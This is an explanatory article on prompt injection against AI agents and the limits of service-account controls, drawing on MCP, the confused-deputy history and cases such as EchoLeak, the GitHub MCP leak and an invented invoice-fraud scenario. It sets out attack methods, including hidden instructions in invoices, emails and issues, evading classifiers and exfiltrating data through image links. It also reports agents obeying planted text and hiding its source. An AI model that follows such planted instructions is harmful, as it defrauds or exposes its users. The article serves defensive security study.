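# Prompt injection and the limits of service-account security for AI agents

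## Service accounts, AI agents and prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow instructions its operator or user did not give. It matters most for AI agents, which are language models that are connected to tools and choose their own actions at run time to complete a task. An attacker who steers an agent may be able to do anything the agent can do, such as send mail, change records or pay bills.

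Companies have let ordinary programs do such things for decades, and they control those programs with service accounts. A service account is an identity for a program instead of a person, with its own credential and permissions. Identity controls establish who is calling and what that caller may do, and they include how an organisation issues, replaces and withdraws credentials. These controls help a good deal against stolen credentials. Prompt injection requires no theft, because the agent uses its own credential to carry out permitted operations for the attacker. Anyone securing an agent therefore needs to know how far identity controls still help and what to add to them.

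### An ordinary program and its service account

A billing service, for example, might read the day's completed orders from a database every night, create an invoice for each, and post the totals to the accounting system. A developer wrote those three calls in advance, and the program makes no others.

Before the accounting system accepts a request, it runs two checks. Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization establishes what that caller may do. A human employee might authenticate with a password and a code from a phone. A service account has no password, so the program presents some other credential. Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* describes two ways to get one. The program can hold a long-lived secret key and use it to obtain an access token, a string of characters that it attaches to its requests. Or the platform running the program can supply a short-lived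 credential automatically, so there is no stored key for someone to copy. Google Cloud recommends avoiding keys wherever possible.

Google's access tokens are bearer tokens, meaning that they work for whoever holds them. Google Cloud warns that if the billing service leaks its token, a stranger can use it to gain the same access. Administrators limit the damage partly by restricting a credential's scope, the operations and resources it permits. Under the principle of least privilege, the billing service's credential should allow only what the service needs, which is to read orders and add invoices, and not let it delete orders or read salaries.

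Least privilege is easy to apply here because the developer can tell from the code which permissions are needed, but it still goes wrong in practice. Scopes are often broader than the job requires. For example, one Google Cloud scope lets a machine read stored files without changing them but cannot limit it to particular storage areas, so Google Cloud recommends a dedicated account with finer permissions. Service accounts also tend to gain access as developers add features, and people forget to remove old permissions.

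Rotation, the regular replacement of credentials, limits how long a stolen credential stays useful. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a draft guide from an industry group, describes the usual procedure, in which a scheduled job issues a new credential, deploys it, and revokes the old one after a short grace period. An administrator who discovers a leak can revoke the credential at once, then check the logs to find out what the thief did with it. Google Cloud's audit logs record which service account made a change but not which application was using the account, which is one reason to give each application its own account.

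All of this suits the billing service because its behaviour is fixed. An administrator who knows that a request came from the billing service has little doubt about its purpose. To make the accounting system do something else, an attacker usually has to steal the credential, alter the code or find a bug in it.

### How an agent works

An agent has no such fixed list of calls. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, contrasts agents with traditional software. Programmers largely write the workflows of traditional software in advance, while an agent can decide its workflow from the task and from whatever enters its input.

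The model itself only turns text into more text. Without tools, it suggests a list of steps and the user carries them out, or, as Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, has it, the user becomes the model's hands. In an agent, ordinary code around the model does that work, in a loop:

1. The code assembles a single input for the model. This holds the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, a description of each available tool, and whatever content the agent has fetched so far.
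2. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is one request to an outside system, with a named operation and arguments. "Read file", with the name of the file, would be a tool call.
3. The surrounding code carries out the call, attaching the agent's credential where the outside system requires one.
4. The code adds the result to the input and runs the model again.

An agent updating a file might run its loop three times, first to read the file, then to write the new version, and finally to report that it has finished. Kim and colleagues distinguish retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something in the world. Many agents also have a memory that carries notes between sessions, and some systems divide planning and acting between several models.

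The model never needs to see the credential, so a developer can keep it out of the model's input. This protects the secret but doesn't control which calls the model proposes, and the surrounding code attaches the same credential regardless of which part of the input led to the call. That input includes fetched content as well as the operator's instructions. For example, a web page that the agent retrieves at step 3 is part of the model's input on the next round.

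Least privilege is also harder to apply to agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish it when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". The billing service's developer could list the calls it would make, but an agent's developer has to guess which ones some future task will need and is tempted to allow too many. The Coalition for Secure AI lists giving agents broad, standing rights "just in case" among the common failures.

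### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. By July 2026, when the project released the current version, developers were downloading MCP's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The Model Context Protocol documentation (2026) defines three kinds of participant: hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application that contains the agent. A server is a program that offers tools for tasks such as searching a database or creating a calendar entry, and it may run on the same machine as the host or be reached over the internet. The host creates a client for each server to maintain the connection.

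A client can request a list of a server's tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a specification of its arguments. The host adds this information to the model's input so the model can choose among the tools. The host intercepts each call the model proposes, routes it to the right server and returns the result to the model as part of the conversation, as in the loop described earlier, but using a common message format.

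The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses existing identity standards for access control. Authorization is optional in its specification, but remote servers that require it accept access tokens under OAuth, a widely used standard for issuing and checking them. Such a server checks an agent's token and then what the token permits, much as the accounting system does with the billing service.

Under the design principles in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host, and each server receives only the information it needs. This protects users' privacy, since a calendar server, for example, does not need a user's medical questions. But it also means that a server normally has only the operation, the arguments and the token to check, without the email or web page that led the model to propose the call. The host has that text, and the protocol makes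 the host responsible for enforcing security policy and obtaining consent. The protocol does not cover how the host manages the text it gives the model.

### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had posted examples of instructing GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to translate a passage into French. The passage was an order to ignore that instruction and produce a taunt. GPT-3 produced the taunt, even when Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks.

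Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the term "prompt injection" and attributed the problem to developers joining their own instructions and a stranger's text into one string. The name echoes SQL injection, an older attack in which text from, say, a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data to the database separately. Willison hoped for a similar separation in language models, but by April 2023 he thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

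In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C, one of the centre's technical directors, explains that prompt injection is hard to prevent because of how language models work. A database engine treats commands differently from data, but a language model predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far and has no built-in boundary between the two. David C accepts that developers can make attacks harder by marking which parts are data or training the model to prioritise the operator's instructions, but he doubts that such techniques will ever stop attacks entirely. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy, a program whose legitimate authority an outsider can use.

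Kim and colleagues distinguish direct from indirect prompt injection by the attacker's access to the agent. In direct prompt injection, the attacker can put text into the request the agent receives, for instance by typing into the chat window or adding lines to a harmless user's message. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the agent and plants instructions in content that the agent will later read. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve the candidate for interview.

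Indirect prompt injection makes much ordinary material suspect. Untrusted text is any content in the model's input that someone other than the operator or the user could have written. For most useful agents, that includes every incoming email, every web page and many shared documents. Such text is untrusted even when its author is honest, because the agent's owner does not control who wrote it.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced and demonstrated indirect prompt injection. One target was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read whatever page the user had open in the Edge browser. The researchers put instructions in a part of the page's code that the browser does not display, and Bing Chat followed them. In one session, it tried over several turns to coax the user into giving their real name, although the planted text stated only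 that goal and not how to achieve it. Bing Chat's filter missed instructions on the page that it would have caught in the chat window.

Greshake and colleagues also built a mock email assistant on GPT-4, with tools for reading mail, sending mail and consulting an address book. An incoming message led the model to look up the user's contacts and forward the message to them, so that it could infect any similar assistant that read it. The mailbox and contacts were simulated. In a further test, on a code-completion tool, the injections were much less effective inside larger programs. The paper shows that these attacks were possible on the models of early 2023, but it gives no success rates.

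### An invoice agent

Paying invoices is a natural job for an agent and an attractive target for attackers. The Coalition for Secure AI illustrates its recommended controls with an invoice-processing agent, and its list of failures includes an invoice agent that alters supplier records and initiates fraudulent payments after a prompt injection. The following case adapts that scenario. The company and numbers are invented, and the agent has wider powers than the Coalition would give it.

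The company's agent reads 200 invoices a day from a shared mailbox. It can look up any of 3,000 suppliers, change a supplier's bank details, schedule payments of up to £20,000 each, and send mail. The company lets it change bank details because suppliers sometimes switch banks and the accounts team no longer wanted to enter the new details by hand. The agent has its own service account, with one credential that covers all these operations.

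When a normal invoice arrives, the agent opens the message, extracts the supplier, amount and due date, and looks up the supplier's record. It then schedules a payment to the bank account on file and emails a confirmation. Nobody in the accounts team needs to be involved. But anyone who knows the mailbox's address can send the agent a document, so every invoice is untrusted text, including the 199 that are genuine.

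The remaining invoice has a real supplier's name on it and is for a plausible amount. Below the payment terms, the attacker has added a paragraph in small grey type, worded as a routine notice to whatever software processes the document. In it, the attacker claims that the supplier has changed banks, gives an account number that is actually the attacker's, and asks for the supplier's record to be updated before any payment goes out.

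If the model treats the paragraph as content, the agent continues its task and the attack fails. If the model treats it as an instruction, its next output is a tool call to change the supplier's bank details, with the attacker's account number as an argument. The surrounding code attaches the credential and sends the call. The finance system authenticates the service account, confirms that it is allowed to change bank details, and updates the record. The agent then schedules a payment to the account on file, as it does for every invoice. The payment for the real supplier's next invoice will also go to the attacker.

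## Deciding whether service-account rules cover the threat

Every identity check in the invoice attack returned the correct result, but the attacker still got the bank details changed. An organisation that already manages service accounts well therefore has to decide whether it can extend its rules to agents or needs something else.

WorkOS, which sells identity software to developers, thinks service-account rules fall short. In *AI agents vs service accounts* (April 2026), it wrote that prompt injection "has no analogue in service-account threat modeling". If that is right, the long experience of protecting ordinary programs is little help in understanding this attack.

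### The argument for a new threat

WorkOS starts with where a program's behaviour comes from. When a billing service charges a customer, it runs code that is kept in a repository and that somebody probably reviewed. Anyone with the source code can in principle list every call the service makes. That list changes only when the code does, and code changes normally go through review and tests and can be undone. An agent has no such list, and it may start to act differently because someone rewords a tool's description, someone upgrades the model, or a conversation goes another way, all while its identity stays the same.

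WorkOS's example is a cron job, a program that runs on a timer. Nobody can get a cron job to send money to a different account by sending it a convincing email. But anyone who can put text where an agent will read it has a chance of triggering any action the agent is authorized to take.

Other writers also contrast agents with service accounts. Okta, in *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026), argues that a service account's code is a security boundary, and that an agent lacks this protection because a clever prompt "can make almost anything sound like a reasonable next step". Valenzuela, in *The Agent Identity Problem*, written for the security training organisation SANS, adds that a service account usually has one function and a small set of calls, so security staff know what normal behaviour looks like. An agent can pass every identity check even after an attacker has changed its goal.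 Vakulov (2026), in *Governing Non-Human Identities in Agentic Systems*, distinguishes agents from "static service accounts" because agents' behaviour is not fixed.

WorkOS and Okta each reach a conclusion that favors their own products. WorkOS concludes that controls built for service accounts don't transfer cleanly to agents, and recommends its own authorization server for them. Okta, which sells tools for managing privileged access, concludes that agent access "isn't a new problem that requires new tools" and that the tools it already sells matter more than ever. Both could still be right about the threat, but their commercial interests are a reason to check the broad claim against the history.

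WorkOS describes a service account's inputs as "trusted by definition", but they often aren't. The billing service in the earlier example reads completed orders, including names and addresses that customers typed. The source code fixes which calls the service makes, but outsiders supply many of the values in those calls. WorkOS also partly withdraws the claim in the same passage by calling prompt injection "the confused deputy problem, scaled up and made routine", since that problem has long affected programs with credentials.

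### The compiler and the billing file

The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells "a nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file called STAT in SYSX, so Tymshare gave it special permission to write files in that directory.

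Tymshare's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. One user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write users' output to SYSX, but the directory didn't have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and somebody with proper access might want output there. It could refuse to write to a file named BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission.

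Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own special permission, and no way to state which it was using for a particular file. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler "switch hats", so that a request to open BILL on the user's authority would fail. This helped until some applications needed more than two hats. Hardy preferred to use capabilities. A capability identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user with no right to the billing records has no capability for them to give.

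Both repairs rely on the compiler's programmers knowing whom each file write was for. The statistics were for Tymshare, and the debugging output was for the user. The invoice agent's code makes no such distinction. The model produces a single tool call, and nothing in it shows whether the company's instructions or the attacker's grey paragraph led to it. *Silent Egress* (2026) distinguishes the traditional cases, where it is unclear which party the deputy is serving, from prompt injection, where it is unclear what the rightful party intended. The accounts team did want the agent to update bank details when a supplier switched banks, but it did not want the attacker's details entered.

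Service identities can also be confused deputies, and the manuals for managing them cover the problem. *The confused deputy problem*, part of Amazon's AWS identity documentation, describes a monitoring company with many customers. Each customer creates a role in its own cloud account and lets the monitoring company use it to read spending data. A dishonest customer guesses the name of another customer's role, which isn't secret, and presents it as its own. The monitoring company then uses its legitimate access to open the wrong customer's account.

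To prevent this, the monitoring company generates an identifier for each customer and includes it in every request it makes for that customer. The real owner sets its role to refuse requests without its own identifier. If the dishonest customer tries again, the monitoring company sends the dishonest customer's identifier and the request fails. The identifier shows which customer the company is acting for, and the dishonest customer can't change it. In the original attack, the attacker steals nothing and every credential is genuine, so prompt injection seems to have at least some analogue among service-account attacks.

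### Attacks through web applications

SQL injection also works by misusing a program's authority. The attacker types part of a database command into an ordinary field, such as the address box on an order form. The program pastes that text into a command of its own, and the database runs the result with the program's credential. CISA and the FBI, in *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), recommend fixing this with parameterised queries. With these, the program sends the database a command with blanks in it, and sends the user's text separately to fill them. The database treats that text as a value whatever it contains, so it doesn't run commands typed into the address box. Filtering out suspicious input is a much weaker defence, because attackers can often get round the filter.

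The MySQL database has offered parameterised queries, the fix for SQL injection, since 2004, but developers still leave them out. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and the FBI issued an alert after attackers used SQL injection against a file-transfer product, affecting thousands of organisations. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues software flaws, ranks SQL injection second in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). Still, developers who use parameterised queries can rely on them.

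In server-side request forgery, an attacker supplies the address to which an application sends a request. For example, if a web application fetches pictures from links that its users provide, an attacker can give it a link to an internal system that outsiders can't reach. The application then makes the request from inside the network with its own access. On Amazon's cloud, an attacker can sometimes steal the service account's credentials this way, because programs on each machine collect them from a local address. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* describes a fix that requires a program to obtain a secret session token with an unusual type of request, then attach the token to every later request. An attacker who controls only the link can't do this. AWS says the change stops the vast majority of these attacks, which is less protection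 than parameterised queries offer against SQL injection.

Cross-site request forgery uses a person's authority instead. The victim is logged in to a bank and visits the attacker's web page, which makes the victim's browser send the bank a payment request. The browser automatically attaches the victim's login cookie, much as the code around a model attaches the agent's credential to whatever call the model proposes. The bank can defend itself by checking which site a request came from. In *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery*, Barth, Jackson and Mitchell found shortcomings in all three main defences in use in 2008. One relied on a header that identifies the page a request came from. According to the group's website, Stanford Web Security Research, data from 283,945 advertisement impressions showed that networks often removed this header for privacy reasons, although it was reliable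 over encrypted connections. The researchers proposed a new header that would raise fewer privacy concerns.

In *CWE-441*, its catalogue entry for the confused deputy, MITRE notes that the idea arguably underlies most attacks of this kind, including SQL injection, because the vulnerable program already has permission to do what the attacker wants. MITRE generally advises that a program acting for someone else should pass that party's identity all the way to the target.

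*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) treats prompt injection as a modern form of the classical injection attacks. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) argues that the model usually gives attackers a route to an old vulnerability rather than creating a new one. It cites a chatbot that turned plain-language requests into database commands and had permission to run any command on any table. An attacker could ask it in English for the whole table of users. Parameterised queries offer little protection in such a design because the model writes the command itself, based on the attacker's text.

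Their account fits the invoice agent less well. The finance system has no classical flaw for the attacker's text to exploit, because the operation is meant to update a supplier's bank details.

### Employees and biometric sensors

Fraudsters were sending accounts clerks false changes of bank details long before companies had AI agents. The fraudster supplies a believable story, and the clerk uses the company's authority to act on it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends thinking of agents as similarly open to deception, partly because the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering (manipulating people) more than crude orders to ignore earlier instructions. Its example is a customer-service employee who can grant refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie and some lies to work, so it uses software to cap refunds and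 flag likely phishing emails. OpenAI suggests giving agents the same controls that a person in their position would work under.

Clerks can't be made impossible to deceive, and OpenAI doesn't promise that models can be. Fortune (2025) quotes the company as writing that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

The Decoder, in *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, calls the comparison between prompt injection and scams misleading. Scams exploit inattention, trust and time pressure, and an employer can train people to resist them. Prompt injection exploits the way language models work, so the vendor has to fix it, and the comparison shifts some of that responsibility to users. The point is fair, but it doesn't much affect OpenAI's practical advice, since a cap on refunds limits the loss whatever causes the mistake. The comparison probably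 also makes agents look safer than they are, because a fraudster has to deceive each clerk separately, while text that works on one company's agent may well work on every other agent built on the same model.

SpruceID, which sells digital identity products, instead compared prompt injection to a presentation attack in its comments on the concept paper by Booth and colleagues. In a presentation attack, someone shows a biometric sensor a fake, such as a photograph of another person's face, and the system grants the impostor that person's authority. Designers of these systems expect such attacks and have an international standard for detecting them, ISO/IEC 30107, but they don't rely on any single control. SpruceID wants agents to be protected in the same way, with limits on what a manipulated agent can do and records that trace each action to a responsible party.

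That is a sensible attitude to borrow, and a shared testing standard is attractive too, but the comparison doesn't quite fit the attack. A successful presentation attack makes the system wrong about who is there. In the invoice attack, the finance system identified the caller correctly, so a better identity check would not have helped.

### Why the old repairs don't fit inside a model

Writing for the UK National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C focused on how injection flaws are fixed more than on the attacks themselves. Parameterised queries work because a database already handles commands and values differently, so a developer only has to keep them separate when passing them in. He gives a similar example from hardware, where some ARM processors can tag each area of memory with its purpose and enforce the tags. A language model has no such built-in boundary, so training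 it to prefer the operator's instructions only adds a distinction from outside, which the model may not follow.

David C considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, because a developer who accepts the comparison will expect to find an equivalent of the parameterised query and may trust a product that claims to be one. He is particularly doubtful about filters that look for known attack phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He prefers the comparison with the confused deputy, though programmers can fix a deputy like Hardy's compiler, while a model is "inherently confusable". Designers should therefore assume that an attacker may get to use any tool the model has access to, and should limit the damage with ordinary code. If the remaining risk is still too high, a language model may be the wrong technology for the job.

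David C also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Like the identifier in AWS's repair, the rule ties permission to whoever is behind a request. It would severely restrict the invoice agent. A stranger who sends an email has no right to schedule payments or change bank details, so an agent that had just read the email couldn't do either. The Record noted in *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* that the rule's author expected it to "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

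Separating instructions from data is also harder for an agent than for a database. A database only has to store or compare the data, but an invoice agent has to act on what it reads, because the amount and due date on a genuine invoice should determine the payment. The company wants the invoice to influence some of the agent's actions and not others, and which ones depends on the company's intentions as much as on the text.

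Quarkslab, a security company, argues that this focus on the model is a mistake because the confused deputy "isn't an AI issue; it's an authorization issue". It built a mock medical assistant with a tool that retrieved patient records by number. A logged-in patient could get another patient's records by asking for them. When Quarkslab told the model to discuss only the current patient, the direct request failed, but an instruction hidden in an uploaded web page still worked. Quarkslab fixed this by making the tool check the requested patient number against the user's login. The hidden instruction then failed even when the model had its original, weaker instructions.

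This works because the tool identifies the patient from the login without relying on the model, so it doesn't matter what the model has read. The invoice agent's login is a much weaker check because the agent legitimately handles all 3,000 suppliers. The finance system needs some other trustworthy fact to check the new account number against.

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) tested a similar case. A simulation of a manipulated model proposed a tool call that would change a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, carried out the call by default because the tool existed and the account number had the right format. A separate policy check refused the identical call because the account wasn't on the operator's preset list of verified accounts. This protection works only if the model can't write to the list,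 even indirectly. The invented company gave up this protection when it let the agent edit the bank details that its payments rely on.

### A verdict on the claim

Taken literally, WorkOS's claim is wrong. Attackers were misusing programs' legitimate authority before most of today's service accounts existed, and Amazon's identity manual has a page on the subject. The new difficulty seems to be that nobody can reliably fix the component being misused. Tymshare could change its compiler, and a web developer can rewrite a query. The developer of the invoice agent can make the model more likely to treat invoices as data, but can't establish that it will always do so.

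Service-account rules never covered this threat by themselves, even for ordinary programs. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it destroy the billing file. In a SQL injection attack, the database receives a valid credential and a permitted command. Developers protected ordinary programs mostly by changing how the code handled other people's requests, so administrators could leave the matter out of their service-account rules. With an agent, that work falls to the systems around the model. Okta and Quarkslab are right that many of the tools for this work already exist, but sound identity practice is only the start of it.

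A model that reliably separated instructions from data would weaken this conclusion. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a September 2026 review, finds that current models still don't. Training them to give more weight to trusted instructions reduces the risk without removing it, and researchers have tested that method mainly on models outside deployed agents. Resistance to prompt injection also varies widely between models. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person does, but says using one won't always be feasible or affordable.

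The standard would have to be high, because attackers can keep trying. Suppose a model obeyed planted instructions once in 1,000 attempts on average, and each attempt was independent. An attacker who sent 1,000 invoices, fewer than three a day for a year, would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts don't help against a parameterised query, because it works the same way on the thousandth attempt as on the first.

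Even perfect separation would leave the invoice agent vulnerable. The attacker could drop the instruction and simply state on the invoice that the supplier has a new bank account. The agent's job includes updating the record when a supplier changes banks, so it could follow its real instructions and still send the money to the attacker. An accounts clerk could make the same mistake. The company would need a way to check the new account without relying on the invoice.

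## Tracing real attacks through the identity controls

A decent incident report usually contains enough detail to work out whether an identity control would have stopped the attack. The test is to assume that one control worked perfectly and check whether the attacker's steps would still have succeeded. Even if they would have, the control may have reduced the loss or made it easier to discover. In the invoice attack, rotating the agent's credential a minute before the fraudulent invoice arrived would have made no difference, because the surrounding code would have attached the new credential to the change of bank details and the finance system would have accepted it.

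Seven identity controls are worth checking against real attacks, and four of them deal with copied credentials. Secret storage keeps outsiders from copying a credential, while rotation and short-lived tokens limit how long a copy works. A token bound to its holder works only with a private key that stays on the holder's machine, so a thief who copies the token alone can't use it.

The other three controls (least privilege, access logs and a separate identity for each agent) apply whether or not anyone steals anything. Separate identities also let an administrator cut off one agent without disturbing other programs.

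The replay also requires the report to show whose authority the attacker used and what passed from one party's control to another's. These facts are simplest when someone has stolen a credential.

### Salesloft Drift: stolen tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that belonged to Salesloft, a sales software company. Customers connected it to systems such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Drift held OAuth tokens that gave it access to those records.

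In August 2025 attackers used stolen Drift tokens to enter customers' Salesforce systems. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an advisory from Google's threat intelligence group, dates the campaign from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attackers counted the records, exported large volumes of them, and searched the exports for passwords and cloud access keys that might give access to other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. On 9 August the attackers also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

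CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* linked the thefts to a "third-party AI agent", which is accurate but easy to misread. Google's account does not describe anyone manipulating Drift's language model. Customers had granted access to Drift, and Salesforce accepted requests from attackers who had stolen Drift's tokens. The attackers could have done the same with tokens from any program that had the same access.

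Secret storage would have stopped this attack if it had kept the tokens out of the attackers' reach, but that was Salesloft's responsibility and its customers could do little about it. Bound tokens would also have stopped it, unless the attackers had obtained the private keys too. The advisory doesn't explain how they got the tokens, so it is hard to know whether the keys would have been safer.

Rotating tokens would have helped only on a tight schedule. If a customer rotated its tokens every 30 days and the theft came at a random point in the cycle, the thief would have had 15 days of use on average, and this campaign took about ten. Shortening the life of access tokens would have achieved little unless the refresh tokens also expired or changed. The Hacker News reported that the attackers took refresh tokens as well, which a program can exchange for new access tokens.

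The remaining controls helped, or could have. Drift had its own connection user in Salesforce, so a customer could search the logs for that user's activity. The attackers deleted their query jobs, but the queries remained in the logs. Investigators could also look for software names and network addresses associated with the attackers, including exit points of Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Least privilege would have limited the theft, since a token that couldn't read support cases couldn't have exported them. In Google Workspace, the attackers could reach an organisation's accounts only if their owners had connected them to Drift.

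On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce. After finding the email thefts, Google advised customers to replace the credentials for everything they had connected to Drift. Customers also had to replace any passwords or keys in the exported records. All of this was ordinary identity work, though there was a lot of it and it was unpleasant to do.

### EchoLeak: an assistant with the right permissions

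Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and files. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security developed an attack on it called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from published material.

The attacker has no account at the victim's company and sends an employee an email. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. Instructions planted in the email lead the model to put confidential details from the documents into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's application requests that address automatically, without a click, which sends the details to the attacker's server. The employee sees at most a broken image.

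Microsoft had defences against each stage of the attack. A classifier looked for injected instructions, but the researchers had worded their email as a request to a human reader. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed one way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch other addresses on request. That last step closely resembles server-side request forgery, in which a trusted service makes a request on an outsider's behalf.

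None of these defences was an identity control. The identity controls permitted Copilot's access because it was using the employee's authority and could read only what the employee could read. The attacker never held a credential, so better credential storage, rotation, shorter lifetimes and bound tokens would not have stopped the attack. Giving Copilot a separate identity might have made its reading easier to distinguish from the employee's, but Copilot would still have needed access to the files to answer the question.

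Least privilege is harder to judge. An attack can expose less if the employee and the assistant have access to fewer files. But Reddy and Gujral also argue that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses email from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. They call this least privilege, which stretches the term, because the employee was entitled to read both the email and the documents. The harm came from combining them in one input. A rule against that has to track where each piece of text came from, which ordinary permissions don't do.

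The company's access log would probably have shown Copilot retrieving permitted files for an employee who had just asked a question, which is routine. The planted instructions also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the answer gave the employee no clue. Reddy and Gujral recommend logging the prompts, the sources and the outgoing requests. With these records, an investigator could connect the email to the image request, though the connection would be harder to trace if an agent had saved the planted text in its memory and acted on it weeks later.

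Even a company that logs its own network traffic can miss an attack of this kind. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares EchoLeak with ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that researchers reported in June 2025. A crafted email led the research agent to find private data in a Gmail inbox and send it to the attacker's web address. The agent made the request from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring software could have had no record of it.

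Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both scores rate what an attacker could do, and Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of attackers weaponising prompt injection to extract data from a production system, but the only known attackers were researchers. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot leak of this kind, which a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. In that attack, a phishing email led Copilot to gather inbox data and put it in a link that the user had to click, whereas EchoLeak required no click.

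Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed the vulnerability on 11 June. Customers didn't have to install anything, and they had no credentials to replace because nobody had stolen any.

### GitHub: one token for public and private work

Narrower permissions would have made much more difference in a case from the same spring. GitHub hosts software projects in public or private repositories, and its official Model Context Protocol server lets an agent work on them. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by two researchers at the Zurich security company Invariant Labs, showed how a stranger could use such an agent to read a user's private repositories.

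The researchers ran the demonstration on their own repositories. The demonstration user had several private repositories and a public one containing a simple game. Anyone on GitHub can file an issue, typically a bug report, on a public repository, and the researchers filed one containing planted instructions. The user then asked Claude 4 Opus, a leading model at the time, to look at the open issues. The model was running as an agent in the desktop application of its developer, Anthropic. It read the issue, opened the private repositories, and copied what it found into a pull request (a proposed change) on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The pull request disclosed the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

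The attack leaked private data through the same account that was entitled to read it. Heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could see the private repositories because the server works on the user's account. The attack did not exploit a bug in the server. Newly issued, well-guarded or bound tokens would not have stopped it, because the agent was the rightful holder and would have used whichever token it had.

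A narrower token would have prevented this leak. The user's request concerned only the public repository. With a token for that repository alone, the agent could still have read the planted issue and tried to follow its instructions, but GitHub would have refused its requests for the private repositories regardless of what the issue said. The attacker could still have tried to make the agent do something harmful in the public repository.

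But many users want the same agent to work on their private code an hour later. Invariant Labs recommends limiting an agent to the repositories it needs, but considers fixed token permissions too rigid. It suggests a rule, enforced outside the model, that lets an agent use only one repository per session. The company sells software for such rules, so it has an interest in finding tokens inadequate. Users could get much of the same protection from separate tokens for public and private work, but most would probably forget to switch between them.

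GitHub's records would presumably have shown the user's account reading private repositories and opening a pull request, both of which the user was allowed to do. A separate identity for the agent would have shown that the agent took these actions. Their connection to the planted issue appears only in the transcript of the agent's session, which the researchers published. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reported that developers could avoid the problem by checking each action before approving it, which the desktop application prompts them to do by default. The researchers suspected that many users choose "always allow" instead.

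Invariant Labs argued that GitHub couldn't fix this by changing the server, whose code was working as intended. GitHub (2025) added a partial defence that August. Its server now checks tool calls involving public repositories for secrets and blocks any it finds. This would help if planted text led an agent to paste an access token into a public comment, but it would probably have missed the leak in the demonstration, because a salary doesn't look like a credential.

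### Alibaba Cloud: instructions from a genuine supplier

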